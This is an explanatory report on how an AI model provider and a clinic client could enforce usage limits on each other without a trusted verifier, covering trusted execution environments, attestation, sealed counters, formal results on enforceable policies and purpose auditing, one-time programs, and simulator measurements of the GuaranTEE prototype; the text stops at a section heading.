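# Enforcing usage agreements between an AI model provider and its client without a trusted verifier

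## What the provider and the client each promise, and what a trusted verifier does

A usage agreement between an AI model provider and its client covers the provider's model and the data that the client runs through it. The provider typically wants to limit how long or how often the client may use the model, while the client wants to limit what the provider may do with the data. A contract can state both limits, and a court can punish a breach that somebody discovers. Whether the parties can check each other while the agreement is running is a technical question. The simplest solution is to have a third party that both trust inspect the software beforehand. The problem is harder when no such party exists.

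Suppose a provider supplies an image model to a clinic that wants help reading X-rays. The clinic runs the model on its own machine for 1,000 inferences (one inference is one run of the model on one image) or for one year, and promises to respect that inference quota and end date. The provider promises to respect a purpose limit, which restricts how it may use the client's data. In this case, it may use the images only for diagnosis. A purpose limit resembles the principle of purpose limitation in data-protection law.

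The provider has reason to worry because its model will sit on a machine it does not control. If the clinic can copy the model file, it can run the copy under other software that counts nothing, so a quota does little unless the model also stays hidden from the clinic. *GUARANTEE* (Siby, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2024), a study of models on phones and other small devices, cites an analysis of about 40,000 Android apps by Sun and colleagues (2021), which found that 41% did not protect their models at all. Where developers had added some protection, such as encryption, simple attacks could overcome it. The analysis is now old and concerns theft rather than overuse, but it suggests how exposed a model is on somebody else's hardware.

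The clinic, for its part, worries that the provider could copy its X-rays. The provider's program has to read every X-ray to diagnose it, and it needs a network connection to fetch the model and later updates. If the connection is encrypted, the clinic cannot tell a request for an update from a copied X-ray being sent out, and the diagnosis would look the same either way. Siby and colleagues raise this as a possibility and do not point to a provider that has misused data in this way.

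### Hardware that hides a program from the machine's owner

On an ordinary computer, the operating system can read every program's memory, and so can whoever controls the operating system. Many machines also run a hypervisor, software that creates and runs virtual machines (simulated computers, each with its own operating system). An ordinary hypervisor can read the memory of all its virtual machines. The clinic owns the machine, so it could read the model from memory.

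A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the computer that the hardware isolates from the operating system, the hypervisor and the owner. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry body, defines confidential computing as protecting data in use by computing inside such an environment. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, the processor fetches encrypted data from memory and decrypts it with a key specific to the running program. The program works on the decrypted data inside the TEE, and the processor encrypts the result before returning it to memory.

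Arm, whose processor designs dominate phones and other small devices, has a version of this called the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). Its TEEs are protected virtual machines called realms. Arm (2025) explains that the hypervisor still creates each realm, gives it memory and schedules its turns on the processor, but can neither observe nor change what the realm executes. The hardware enforces this by checking every memory access against a table that only the most privileged firmware (low-level software that comes with the chip) can alter. In *Confidential Computing on Arm*, Mordaunt (2026) writes that the host controls whether a realm runs but is "locked out of what the Realm computes". CCA can't guarantee that a realm will run, because the clinic can always switch the machine off.

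Isolation alone gives the provider no reason to send its model, because the provider cannot tell remotely whether the TEE is real or whether the software in it has been altered. It needs a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the software in the TEE, a short value that changes if anyone changes even one byte. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013) explains how Intel's SGX, an early TEE, produces one. As the processor builds the TEE, it logs the contents, position and security settings of each block of memory, then hashes the log. The hash is final before any of the code runs.

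ANSSI points out that many current TEEs allow software to add memory after start-up, and that the measurement does not reflect the contents of that memory. The usual remedy is for the measured code to check the next piece of code before launching it, for that piece to check the one after, and so on. A reviewer then has to read the initial code carefully enough to be sure that it launches nothing unchecked.

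Attestation gives the distant party the measurement in a signed report. In the exchange that Anati and colleagues describe, the distant party first sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report. The TEE generates a new public key, and the platform signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and the key. The distant party checks the signature, compares the measurement with the one it expects, and uses the key to send its secret only to that TEE.

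In the clinic's case, the secret is the model. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, includes this among its reference cases. A service releases a machine-learning model, or the key that decrypts it, only to a device that passes attestation, and the attacker may be the customer. Another case covers confidential data, such as health data, so in principle a clinic could demand an attestation before releasing its images, just as a provider does before releasing its model.

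The signature can be trusted only as far as the key behind it. Each chip holds secret keys in its hardware, and the chip maker signs certificates for them, so anyone can trace the chain back to a root key the maker has published. *Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture Reference Attestation Token*, a draft specification by Frost, Fossati and Mandyam (2026), describes CCA's report as having two parts. The first is a statement about the chip's identity, state and firmware, signed with the hardware platform's key. The second is a statement about the realm. A hash binds the two so that nobody can pair a sound platform's statement with one about a realm on another machine.

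A TEE loses its contents when it shuts down, so the count of inferences needed to enforce the quota would be lost whenever the clinic restarted its machine. Sealed storage preserves the count across restarts. The hardware derives an encryption key from the chip and the software's identity, and the software uses that key to encrypt the count, and any other data it must keep, before writing it to the ordinary disk. In SGX, the software's author can tie the key to one exact version, which prevents an updated program from opening the old file, or to the signature that all versions share, which lets later versions open it.

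Sealing hides the count from the clinic and reveals any tampering with it, but does not by itself stop the clinic from restoring an older copy of the file. Suppose the sealed file records 900 inferences and the clinic replaces it with an earlier copy that records 100. The earlier copy is genuine, so it still opens. Anati and colleagues note that protection against such replay needs an additional service from the platform, such as a counter that can only go up. An inference quota on the client's own machine therefore depends on freshness, the guarantee that a TEE resumes from its latest saved state.

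### A model on the client's device and a model on the provider's servers

With the model in the clinic, the X-rays can stay in the building, and the clinic can unplug the network cable if it grows suspicious. The provider sees only what the software reports back. The inferences are counted on a machine owned by the clinic, the party whose use the count limits, and the clinic can open the case. According to ANSSI, hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise their TEEs will withstand. Birkholz and colleagues observe that people may trust a device on their own premises when they would not trust one that others own. Here that gives the clinic a reason to trust the machine but leaves the provider exposed.

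Suitable hardware is also scarce on the client's side. Intel has withdrawn SGX from end-user devices (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025, *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*), and ANSSI reports that manufacturers in general now reserve these features for servers. Sources conflict on whether CCA hardware is available. *RealmEye* (2026), an August paper on inspecting realms from outside, says that commercial CCA hardware is not yet available. However, Microsoft says its Cobalt 200 processor implements CCA, and at its Build conference Microsoft (2026) announced an early access preview of virtual machines that run on the chip. Cobalt 200 is a processor for cloud servers, though, so a clinic cannot install one in its own office.

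If the provider keeps the model on its own servers, it receives every request, so it can count inferences itself and refuse the 1,001st, and it can end the service after a year without any special hardware. The clinic can keep its own count of requests and compare. But the clinic now has to send its X-rays to a machine that the provider owns, administers and can physically access.

A TEE could in principle shield the images there too. Mordaunt describes a use of CCA that hides a model's weights (its learned numbers) from the host and the user's input from the model's owner. This works only if the code inside the realm does not pass the input on. ANSSI is skeptical of the ready-made "confidential services" that cloud companies sell. It argues that the company controls the whole service and shares it among many users, so no single user can meaningfully attest it. A model provider that hosts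 its own model is in much the same position.

ANSSI regards confidential computing as a useful extra layer of defense, but as insufficient against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. This limit matters in both arrangements because the party that controls the machine is one the other party has reason to doubt. In the clinic the administrator is the client, and on the provider's servers it is the provider.

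### Who vets the software, and who checks the signature

The word "verifier" refers to two different jobs in this literature. For Birkholz and colleagues, a verifier examines the evidence that a device sends and passes a result to the party that must decide whether to rely on the device. In *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), the verifier parses the evidence, checks the signature and certificates against what the chip maker has endorsed, compares the reported values with a list of reference values, and signs the outcome. It does not have to read the software that runs in the TEE. The reference values come from elsewhere, and a hash belongs on the list only because somebody decided that the software it identifies was fit to run.

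The trusted verifier in the work of Siby and colleagues makes that decision. It publishes realm images, each containing an operating system and everything else a realm needs to run the provider's model. The clinic downloads an image and starts a realm from it, by which point the trusted verifier has finished its work. The realm then sends the provider an attestation, and the provider checks it and sends the model over an encrypted connection. The provider therefore acts as its own attestation checker. Birkholz and colleagues expressly allow this, since one organization can hold several roles at once.

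The image also contains the usage limits. Siby and colleagues suggest that the code that runs the model could also count inferences or check the date, and that the realm could send the hypervisor a shutdown request once the limit is reached. Abdollahi and colleagues, from the same group, keep this arrangement a year later and state its assumption that the provider and client distrust each other but both trust the images that the trusted verifier offers.

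A good trusted verifier could read the code and confirm to the clinic and its provider that the program stops after 1,000 inferences and sends no X-rays to anyone. The clinic would know which image it had started, and the provider would see that image's hash in the attestation. Both would depend on how carefully the verifier had read the code, because the attestation would look the same after a careless reading. Siby and colleagues do not describe how the verifier examines an image or who might pay it to do so.

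### When the provider supplies the image

Siby and colleagues discuss usage agreements without a trusted verifier after presenting GuaranTEE, a prototype they tested on a simulator. In their example, the model provider supplies the realm image. The client then needs assurance that the provider's code will use the client's data only for the agreed purposes, and the provider needs assurance that the client will not use the service beyond the agreed time or number of inferences. Siby and colleagues add that the mechanisms for this would affect the whole life of the model on the device, from inference through updates to termination.

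Attestation still helps the provider, which can confirm that its own image is running in a genuine realm before it sends the model. The clinic learns little from the same report. It can use the hash to confirm that the program is the one the provider wrote, but not to find out whether that program keeps copies of X-rays. The clinic could ask for the source code, read it, build the image itself and compare the hashes. ANSSI recommends that cloud companies make this kind of rebuilding possible for the components they add to a customer's virtual machine. But the clinic would then be doing the trusted verifier's job with whatever expertise its staff have, and the provider would have to show its code to a customer.

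The provider needs assurance about the quota even though its own code does the counting, because the measurement shows only that an image containing a counter began to run. It does not show how many inferences have taken place since, or whether the clinic has restarted the realm from an older sealed file. A one-year limit also needs a source of time that the clinic cannot set back.

Siby and colleagues suggest two additions to CCA but do not work out a design for either. One is support for policy enforcement in the architecture itself, so that compliance with the agreement would not depend entirely on code that one party wrote. The other is better runtime attestation, meaning evidence about what a TEE has done or how it has changed since it started. CCA already has a limited form of this. As Frost and colleagues describe it, the firmware reports the realm's initial contents together with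 any later measurements that the code inside the realm provides. That may be useful to a provider checking its own image, but a clinic that doubts the provider's code would have to rely on that same code for the later measurements.

Even with both additions, the clinic and the provider would both still have to trust the chip maker. Birkholz and colleagues write that whoever checks an attestation must trust the manufacturer or its hardware. Frost and colleagues define the root of trust as the part of the platform that has to be "implicitly trusted", because nothing beneath it could check it. Abdollahi and colleagues assume trusted hardware, and Sadri Sinaki and colleagues assume that a TEE cannot sign false statements about itself. A manufacturer that kept copies of the keys, or a government that forced it to hand them over, could break those assumptions for both parties at once. ANSSI notes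 that vendors exclude such attackers from the threats their products are meant to stop. It also reports that secret keys have leaked, and that none of the main TEE platforms has yet been evaluated under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products.

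## Formal results on which limits can be enforced

Siby and colleagues would like the architecture to enforce usage agreements, but they do not work out which terms it could enforce. Computer scientists have long studied that question, usually for operating systems, hospital records or digital music. Their results suggest that some terms of the clinic's agreement are much harder to enforce than others. Software on suitable hardware can enforce a quota or an end date by watching the model run and stopping it before it breaks the limit. Detecting a leak requires comparing what the program did with what it would have done on other X-rays. A breach of the purpose limit may leave no trace, because the same action can serve a permitted purpose or a forbidden one.

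### Quotas and end dates

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules an execution monitor can enforce. An execution monitor watches a program step by step and terminates it if the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating system access controls work this way. The monitor has a record of what the program has done so far, but no information about what the program will do later or would have done with different input.

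Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions. The monitor must be able to judge each run in isolation. Nothing later in a run can undo a violation. And every violation must occur after a finite number of steps, or the monitor could never act on it. A rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property, which means roughly that some particular bad thing never happens. More exactly, let Γ be the set of runs that the rule permits. Γ is a safety property if every forbidden run σ has some step i such that the first i steps of σ, followed by any continuation τ, form a forbidden run.

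The clinic's quota fits this definition. The bad thing is the 1,001st inference, and nothing the clinic does afterwards can undo it. Schneider describes monitors as automata, which change state as the program takes steps. For the quota, the state is a number from 0 to 1,000, which fits in ten bits of memory. Each inference adds one, and at 1,000 the automaton has no move for another inference, so the monitor halts the program if it attempts one.

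A monitor can also enforce an end date by refusing any inference after that date, provided that it has a clock the clinic cannot set back. Some other rules about time cannot be enforced. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, but no monitor can enforce it, because the passage of time alone can break the rule, and halting the program does not stop the clock. Basin and colleagues (2012) later built this distinction into the theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. They give conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for enforcement, whereas Schneider had shown only that an enforceable rule must be a safety property.

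A monitor is much less useful to a clinic that wants to be sure it gets the 1,000 inferences it paid for. In an example from electronic commerce, Schneider shows that a monitor can bar a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except serving the customer. The seller can still choose to do nothing. A promise of eventual service is not a safety property, since any unfinished run might yet end in service. A deadline would make it one, but to enforce the deadline the monitor would again need to stop the clock. Monitors that can also suppress a program's actions, or insert actions on its behalf, can enforce some rules that are not safety properties, though the quota doesn't need these extra powers.

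A quota does need a monitor that sees every inference and whose state nobody else can change. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that a rule about messages has to cover them all. A quota likewise has to cover every way of running the model. If the clinic restores an old sealed file, the automaton returns to an earlier state. It then applies its rule correctly but doesn't count the inferences run since that file was saved.

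Schneider also describes an alternative to monitoring called proof-carrying code. The supplier sends a program together with a proof that it obeys a rule, and the recipient's machine checks the proof before running the program. This is attractive where there is no trusted verifier, because the recipient can rely on a mechanical check rather than anybody's opinion of the code. People wrote the first such proofs by hand, and as of 2000 compilers could produce them automatically only for certain rules. The recipient also has to be able to state the rule it wants proved, which is harder for the clinic's terms than for the provider's.

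### Leaks

Suppose the provider's program sends a short update request after every X-ray, and the request has two forms, A and B. One version of the program picks the form at random, so the provider learns nothing about the patient from the form. This version has four possible runs: a fracture followed by A, a fracture followed by B, no fracture followed by A, and no fracture followed by B. A second version sends A whenever it finds a fracture and B whenever it does not. It has only two possible runs, both of which the first version could also produce, but the provider can tell the diagnosis from each request.

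A monitor that judges runs one at a time can't accept all four runs of the harmless program and reject the leaky one, because both of the leaky program's runs are among those four. Schneider uses this kind of argument to show that rules on information flow are not safety properties. Removing some of a program's runs can create a leak, but it can never violate a safety property that the program already satisfied.

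*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general theory of such rules. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, and a program satisfies it if each of its runs is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of such sets, and a program satisfies it only if the set of all its possible runs is one of them. Clarkson and Schneider prove that every hyperproperty combines a safety part with a liveness part, which requires that something good eventually happens. They also give a method for verifying safety hyperproperties, which covers earlier techniques for showing that a program does not leak information.

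The clinic could expose the leaky program above in two runs by processing two different X-rays under otherwise identical circumstances and comparing the update requests. Encryption makes this harder, because encrypted messages normally differ even when their contents are the same. If the clinic found no difference, it would have learned only about the X-rays it tried, so a program that copied one scan in ten thousand would probably pass.

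Covering every possible run requires analyzing the program itself. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the languages developed over the past decade for stating such rules, along with algorithms for checking them. Some of these algorithms are for monitoring, which uses observed runs, and others are for model checking, which uses a description of the system. The clinic would have to get that description from the provider and confirm that it matched the program in the realm.

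A monitor can still prevent leaks if it enforces a stricter rule than the one the clinic cares about. Schneider's simplest example is a two-state automaton that forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. If the clinic applied this rule to X-rays, the program could not send a copy of one in a message, but after reading the first X-ray it also could not fetch an update or report its inference count. Schneider points out that a stricter rule may forbid harmless runs, and that the strictest rule forbids every run. Designers of sandboxes for a provider's code must also choose how much harmless communication to give up.

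### Purposes

Blocking leaks does not fully enforce the purpose limit. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the X-rays have to leave the clinic, and the clinic wants to know what the provider does with them. A rule on purposes needs a definition of what it means to do something for a purpose. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, found that earlier enforcement methods all started from actions that people had labeled with purposes by intuition alone.

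By their own definition, an action is for a purpose if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose as well as possible. The action does not have to succeed. A physician who sends a record to a specialist for a diagnosis has sent it for diagnosis even if the specialist cannot make one. The action also does not have to be necessary, since the physician might have ordered an MRI instead. But it must contribute something. If the physician could leave it out of the plan and do just as well, it was not for that purpose.

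Tschantz and colleagues make this precise with a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices with uncertain results. The model has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability t(s, a)(s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward r(s, a) measures how far the action serves the purpose, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards worth less. A strategy σ picks one action for each state. Its value is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of whatever may come next:

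V(σ, s) = r(s, σ(s)) + γ Σ t(s, σ(s))(s′) · V(σ, s′)

Someone who acts only for the purpose will follow a strategy with the highest possible value. Tschantz and colleagues also exclude strategies with unnecessary steps, such as sending the record somewhere after the diagnosis is complete.

Their main example is a hospital physician who also owns a private practice that analyzes X-rays. The hospital lets him send records there only for treatment. In the model, he takes an X-ray, and with probability 0.9 it is clear enough for a diagnosis. Otherwise he has to send it to his practice, whose analysis succeeds with probability 0.8. A diagnosis earns a reward of 12, and the other actions earn nothing.

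Suppose first that the log shows a clear X-ray and that the physician sent it to his practice before making the diagnosis. With a discount factor of 0.9, an immediate diagnosis would have been worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. Sending the X-ray first delayed the diagnosis by a step and reduced its value to 0.81 × 12 = 9.72. Nobody who planned only for treatment would have done this, so the auditor can conclude that the physician broke the rule.

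Now suppose that the X-ray was unclear and sending it to the practice was the best available treatment. If the auditor replaces the reward for treatment with one for profit, which pays 9 for each referral and nothing for a diagnosis, sending the X-ray is again the best move. The log is therefore the same for either purpose, and Tschantz and colleagues write that the physician has "tenable deniability". In their model, a physician who cared only about profit would refer clear X-rays as well, so the auditor might detect that purpose from other patients' records, but not from this one.

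The auditing method generalizes these comparisons. The auditor works out every course of action that someone planning for the permitted purpose might have taken, and checks whether the logged behavior is among them. If it is not, there was a violation, but a match is inconclusive because a forbidden purpose might have led to the same behavior. Tschantz and colleagues "consider proving compliance practically impossible" for rules of this kind, but regard the loss as small, since a person who passes is at least behaving as the rule requires.

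That may be enough for a hospital that audits its own physicians, but it is less reassuring for a clinic that worries about copies. A provider might keep a blurry X-ray overnight to give it a second reading or to train its next model, and it has to store the image in both cases. The harm to the clinic comes from what happens to the copy later, which the clinic has no log of.

The wording of the purpose limit also affects what an auditor can prove. "Only for diagnosis" is what Tschantz and colleagues call an exclusivity rule, for which an auditor can prove a breach but not compliance. "Not for training" is a prohibitive rule, for which an auditor can prove compliance but not a breach. The provider has complied if no plan for training would have included the logged actions. If some plan would have included them, the auditor can prove neither compliance nor a breach. An agreement with both clauses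 would let an auditor concentrate on actions that could serve training but not diagnosis.

All of this requires an auditor with a reliable log and a good model of the provider's options. Tschantz and colleagues explicitly assume a trusted auditor, which is close to what the clinic and the provider lack. The computation is feasible for small cases. On a laptop of the time, one audit took between 1.3 and 27 seconds with 1,088 states, and between about 4 and 70 minutes with 16,250.

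Tschantz and colleagues also tested whether their definition matches ordinary usage. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 187 responses after excluding 20 people who had misread the scenarios. In each scenario, a hospital case worker shared a patient's record with a specialist under a policy that allowed sharing only for treatment. When the worker planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95% said the worker had obeyed the policy. When the worker planned only to cut costs but the treatment happened to succeed, 71% said the worker had not obeyed the policy, and 24% said the worker had obeyed it. The questions mentioned plans, which may have influenced the answers. Even so, the results suggest that most people who read "only for diagnosis" in a contract will take it as a limit on the provider's plans, which the clinic can't observe.

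Real organizations usually have several purposes at once. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), an earlier technical report by the same authors, concedes that this complicates the definition, since actions within a single plan may be for different purposes. The follow-up, *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (2013), extends the account from actions to the use of information. It models a planner that does not know everything about the current state, so information can be valuable to the plan.

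De Masellis, Ghidini and Ranise (2015), in *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies*, argue that existing proposals define purpose ambiguously, don't support enforcement while a program runs, or both. They propose a framework based on temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. An older method by Hayati and Abadi, which Tschantz and colleagues discuss, attaches purpose labels to both data and code, and rejects a program if data can reach code with a different label. A machine can check these labels, which take the place of the provider's plans. But somebody still has to decide that a piece of code deserves the label "diagnosis", and without a trusted verifier the provider would be labeling its own code.

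### The clinic's agreement as a set of usage rules

Traditional access control decides once, when someone asks to open a file. *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) proposed a broader framework in which decisions can continue during use and use can change the facts that later decisions depend on. The letters A, B and C stand for three kinds of rule. Authorizations depend on attributes of the user and of the thing used, such as the user's remaining credit. Obligations are actions someone must take before or during use, such as accepting a license. Conditions depend on the surroundings, such as the time of day.

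In their notation, "allowed ⇒" introduces a requirement for use to begin, and "stopped ⇐" introduces a reason to end it. The clinic's agreement might then look like this:

| Term | Kind of rule | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 inferences | Authorization, checked before each use | allowed(clinic, model, run) ⇒ left(clinic) ≥ 1; then left(clinic) = left(clinic) − 1 |
| One year | Condition, checked before and during use | allowed(clinic, model, run) ⇒ today ≤ end date; stopped(clinic, model, run) ⇐ today > end date |
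| Diagnosis only | Authorization, checked before each use | allowed(provider, X-ray, read) ⇒ purpose(provider) = diagnosis |
| Deletion after use | Obligation, checked before the next use | allowed(provider, next X-ray, read) ⇒ fulfilled(provider, last X-ray, delete) |

The rules for the quota and the end date closely follow Park and Sandhu's own examples of prepaid credit and working hours. The rule for diagnosis is easy to write but hard to apply, because the system has to learn the provider's purpose, and the obvious source is the provider. The deletion rule has a similar problem with hidden copies. It also does not cover the final X-ray, because there is no later request to refuse. Park and Sandhu set aside what they call global obligations, which fall due after use and affect only future requests.

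Park and Sandhu recognize that usage control can run in both directions. A publisher may want to restrict what customers do with a song, and customers may want to restrict what a company does with their personal details. But Park and Sandhu's core model covers only the party that uses something, and they leave for later the case where several parties hold rights against each other. The table therefore contains two unconnected sets of rules, one binding the clinic and one binding the provider. These rules don't determine, for instance, whether the clinic may keep using the AI model after the provider has misused an X-ray.

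Later work has mostly tried to define precisely what such rules mean. *Formal Model and Policy Specification of Usage Control*, by Zhang, Parisi-Presicce and colleagues, restates the model as sequences of system states in an extension of temporal logic. *Specifying a Usage Control System* identifies continuing difficulties with ongoing checks, obligations and simultaneous requests. Simultaneous requests can affect even a simple quota. If the clinic submits two X-rays at the same moment with one inference left, a poorly designed system may check both requests before it subtracts either from the quota.

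### Programs that can run only once

If the whole package, including the monitor, is ordinary software, the clinic can save a copy before the first inference and go back to it whenever the monitor's count reaches the limit. Scrambling the code would not help, because the clinic can copy the program without understanding it. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008) conclude in *One-Time Programs* that software alone can't limit its own runs, because "any piece of software can be copied and run again". They then ask how little hardware would be enough.

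The proposed solution is a small memory device that holds two secret keys, k₀ and k₁. The user enters a bit, 0 or 1. The device outputs the matching key and destroys the other, so the user can never have both. It does not run the program or keep a count.

The rest of the construction is a garbled circuit, an encrypted program that a user can run only with the right keys. Roughly speaking, each bit of the input has its own memory device, which holds one key for each value the bit might take. Suppose the user wants to run the program on 101. They collect k₁ from the first device, k₀ from the second and k₁ from the third, and these keys reveal the output for 101 and for no other input. To run the program on 100 as well, the user would need k₀ from the third device, which no longer exists. The user can copy the encrypted program, but can't run the copies on another input without more keys.

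*Founding Cryptography on Tamper-Proof Hardware Tokens* (Goyal, Ishai and colleagues, 2010) notes that the idea extends from one run to any fixed number of runs, which is what an inference quota requires. However, the clinic would need one pair of keys for each bit of input. An X-ray of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, would require 8 million pairs, and the clinic's full quota would require 8 billion. The provider would also have to supply a freshly encrypted copy of the model for each run.

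Engineers have tried to bring one-time programs closer to practice. *Hardware Implementation of One-Time Programs and Evaluation as Practical Leakage-Resilient Primitives* (2010) treats them as a general defense against side channels, unintended signals such as a chip's power use that can reveal its secrets. In 2022, the cryptographer Matthew Green still reported that "the hardware required by scientists does not actually exist". His blog post that year, *One-Time Programs*, describes an attempt to build such programs from hardware already in phones and cloud services.

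One-time programs protect the provider much more than the client. In the setting Goyal and colleagues describe, an honest sender supplies the program and a possibly malicious receiver runs it. In the clinic's case the provider is the sender, so the definition assumes that the party the clinic distrusts is honest. Unplugging the network cable would still protect the clinic's X-rays, but the one-time program would add nothing to that protection.

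### What the proofs assume about hardware

Schneider's results require that the monitored program cannot interfere with the monitor. For a quota, the monitor needs protection from the clinic's operating system, which a TEE can provide. The provider's program may run in the same realm as the monitor, since the provider has no reason to sabotage its own quota. For a rule against leaks, the monitor must be protected from the provider's program, because that program might leak the data, and the clinic must have some reason to believe that this protection is in place. If one monitor is to enforce both kinds of rule, the hardware has to protect it from both parties.

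Park and Sandhu likewise assume trusted hardware and software on the client's machine for any control that continues after the provider hands something over. They also assume a trusted source for changeable facts, such as the number of inferences left, and deliberately leave the design of both to others. Applying their model to the clinic's quota therefore means assuming that the count is fresh.

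Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum ask for much simpler hardware, which people can examine more easily, but each device must always destroy the unused key and never let anyone read both keys beforehand. If the clinic could open the devices and copy every key, it could run the model on any X-ray as often as it liked, and encrypting the program would not prevent this.

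## Simulator experiments with a provider's model on a client's device

GuaranTEE avoids the enormous overhead of one-time programs by relying more on the hardware. The model runs in its ordinary form inside a realm, and the chip stops the clinic from reading it. Siby and colleagues built the prototype in 2024 to find out whether a whole model could run this way on a phone or similar device, and how much overhead this would add. No device with CCA was available, so they used Arm's simulator, Fixed Virtual Platforms.

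### The parts of CCA on the client's device

Many Arm devices already have an older TEE called TrustZone. It divides the processor between a normal world for the operating system and apps and a secure world for a few sensitive services. In OP-TEE, an open-source implementation, the secure world has only about 16 to 64 megabytes of memory, and device makers restrict whose programs may run there. Some researchers worked around the memory limit by putting only part of a model in the TEE. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2024) showed that the part left outside can still reveal private information about the training data.

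CCA adds a realm world, where realms run, and a root world for the most privileged firmware. The hypervisor stays in the normal world. To create or end a realm, it must send a request to the Realm Management Monitor (RMM), a small piece of firmware in the realm world. The RMM checks that the request is valid before carrying it out. It also isolates realms from each other, measures their initial contents and assembles their attestation reports. The Secure Monitor, in the root world, switches the processor between worlds and controls the table that records which world owns each page of memory. A realm can read normal-world memory, which is how it receives its inputs.

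Siby and colleagues treat everything in the normal world as malicious, including the apps and the hypervisor. They trust the RMM and the Secure Monitor. Abdollahi and colleagues later defend this choice by citing the small size of this firmware and formal proofs about the RMM. Side channels are out of scope. The provider wants to hide the model's internals and ensure the client uses the model only for inference. The threat model excludes a provider that misuses the client's data, because the client is supposed to trust the verifier's image. The experiments therefore do not test the purpose limit.

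### From the realm image to a model update

In the clinic's case, the eight steps would work as follows:

1. An app on the clinic's machine downloads a realm image from the trusted verifier.
2. The app asks the hypervisor to create a realm. The hypervisor hands over memory, and the RMM copies the image into it and measures the contents. Once the realm is active, the hypervisor can no longer have anything added to it.
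3. The realm starts its operating system and opens an encrypted connection to the provider.
4. The provider asks for an attestation report, which the realm obtains from the RMM and passes on.
5. The provider checks the report and sends the model.
6. The realm announces to the normal world that the model is ready.
7. The app puts an X-ray in normal-world memory. The realm reads it, runs the model and writes the diagnosis back.
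8. The realm periodically asks the provider for updates, and the provider may want a new attestation report before it sends one.

The X-ray and the diagnosis pass through memory that CCA does not protect. Malware on the clinic's machine could replace the X-ray before the realm reads it, or change the diagnosis afterwards. Siby and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that realms might in future take their inputs directly from secure peripherals.

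### The cost of running a model in a realm

Siby and colleagues tested a 16-megabyte version of MobileNet, an image-recognition model. They ran it in a realm and in an ordinary virtual machine on the same simulator, and exchanged images and results through a shared folder in both cases. Each run covered 40 images, and they did five runs. One inference took an average of 361.6 million instructions in the realm and 222.2 million in the ordinary virtual machine, or about 1.6 times as many. (The paper's introduction and conclusion give the figure as 1.7.)

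The extra instructions come mainly from interruptions. A timer regularly returns control of the processor to the hypervisor so that other programs can run. Control goes straight from an ordinary virtual machine to the hypervisor, but from a realm it has to pass through the RMM and the Secure Monitor first.

The ratio of 1.6 is also uncertain, because Siby and colleagues could see only the total number of instructions the simulator executed, so they measured the background activity separately and subtracted it. The results for the ordinary virtual machine had a standard deviation of 46.5 million instructions, compared with 4.4 million for the realm.

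Even an exact instruction count would not show how long the clinic would wait for a diagnosis. On a real chip, an instruction that reads from memory finishes much sooner if the data is already in the cache, a small store of recently used data. According to *RealmEye*, the simulator does not model the caches, the similar store for recently used memory addresses, or the pipeline that lets a processor work on several instructions at once. One operation in that study, four memory reads in a row, took 4,523 cycles on the simulator, but its speed on hardware would depend heavily on what was in the caches.

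Siby and colleagues report times but warn that they are inaccurate. An inference took about 34 seconds in the realm and 27 seconds in the ordinary virtual machine. The ratio is about 1.3 rather than 1.6, and the times reflect the desktop computer that ran the simulation.

Starting a realm took far more computation than running the model. It took 18.9 billion instructions, 26.6 times as many as starting the ordinary virtual machine. Shutting the realm down took 9.2 times as many as shutting down the ordinary machine. When Siby and colleagues enlarged the image from 98 to 139 megabytes, the start-up ratio rose to 37.5. They recommend leaving everything unnecessary out of the image, which would presumably also make it easier for a verifier to read.

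Starting the realm takes about as many instructions as 52 inferences. If the clinic starts it once for the full quota of 1,000 inferences, this adds about 5% to the instructions for each inference, but a clinic that started a new realm for every X-ray would use nearly all its computing for start-up.

### Attestation, limits and termination

The prototype has no working attestation because the simulator did not include the hardware security module that produces the platform's half of the attestation report. The experiment shows that a model can run in a simulated realm, but not that a provider can confirm this remotely, which it is supposed to do before sending its model.

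Siby and colleagues only describe the usage limits and report no experiment in which a client reached a limit or tried to get around one.

A realm that reaches its limit can only request that the hypervisor shut it down. Siby and colleagues treat the hypervisor as malicious, so it might ignore the request. The code in the image could presumably stop processing X-rays, in which case the clinic would gain little by keeping the realm running, but they do not discuss this.

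The hypervisor can also prevent a realm from starting, or stop it while it still has inferences left, because CCA does not guarantee availability. Siby and colleagues assume that the hypervisor will not interfere with the realm's creation or execution, and leave better guarantees to future work. Abdollahi and colleagues make a similar assumption and argue that breaking it would make the service worse without exposing the model.

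That argument applies to the model's secrecy but not to the quota. If the hypervisor ends the realm and the clinic starts a new one, the new realm has to request the model again, so the provider could notice the restart. But the new realm's counter would start at zero unless the provider or a saved file supplied the old value, and a saved file raises the freshness problem again.

### Eight models on the same simulator

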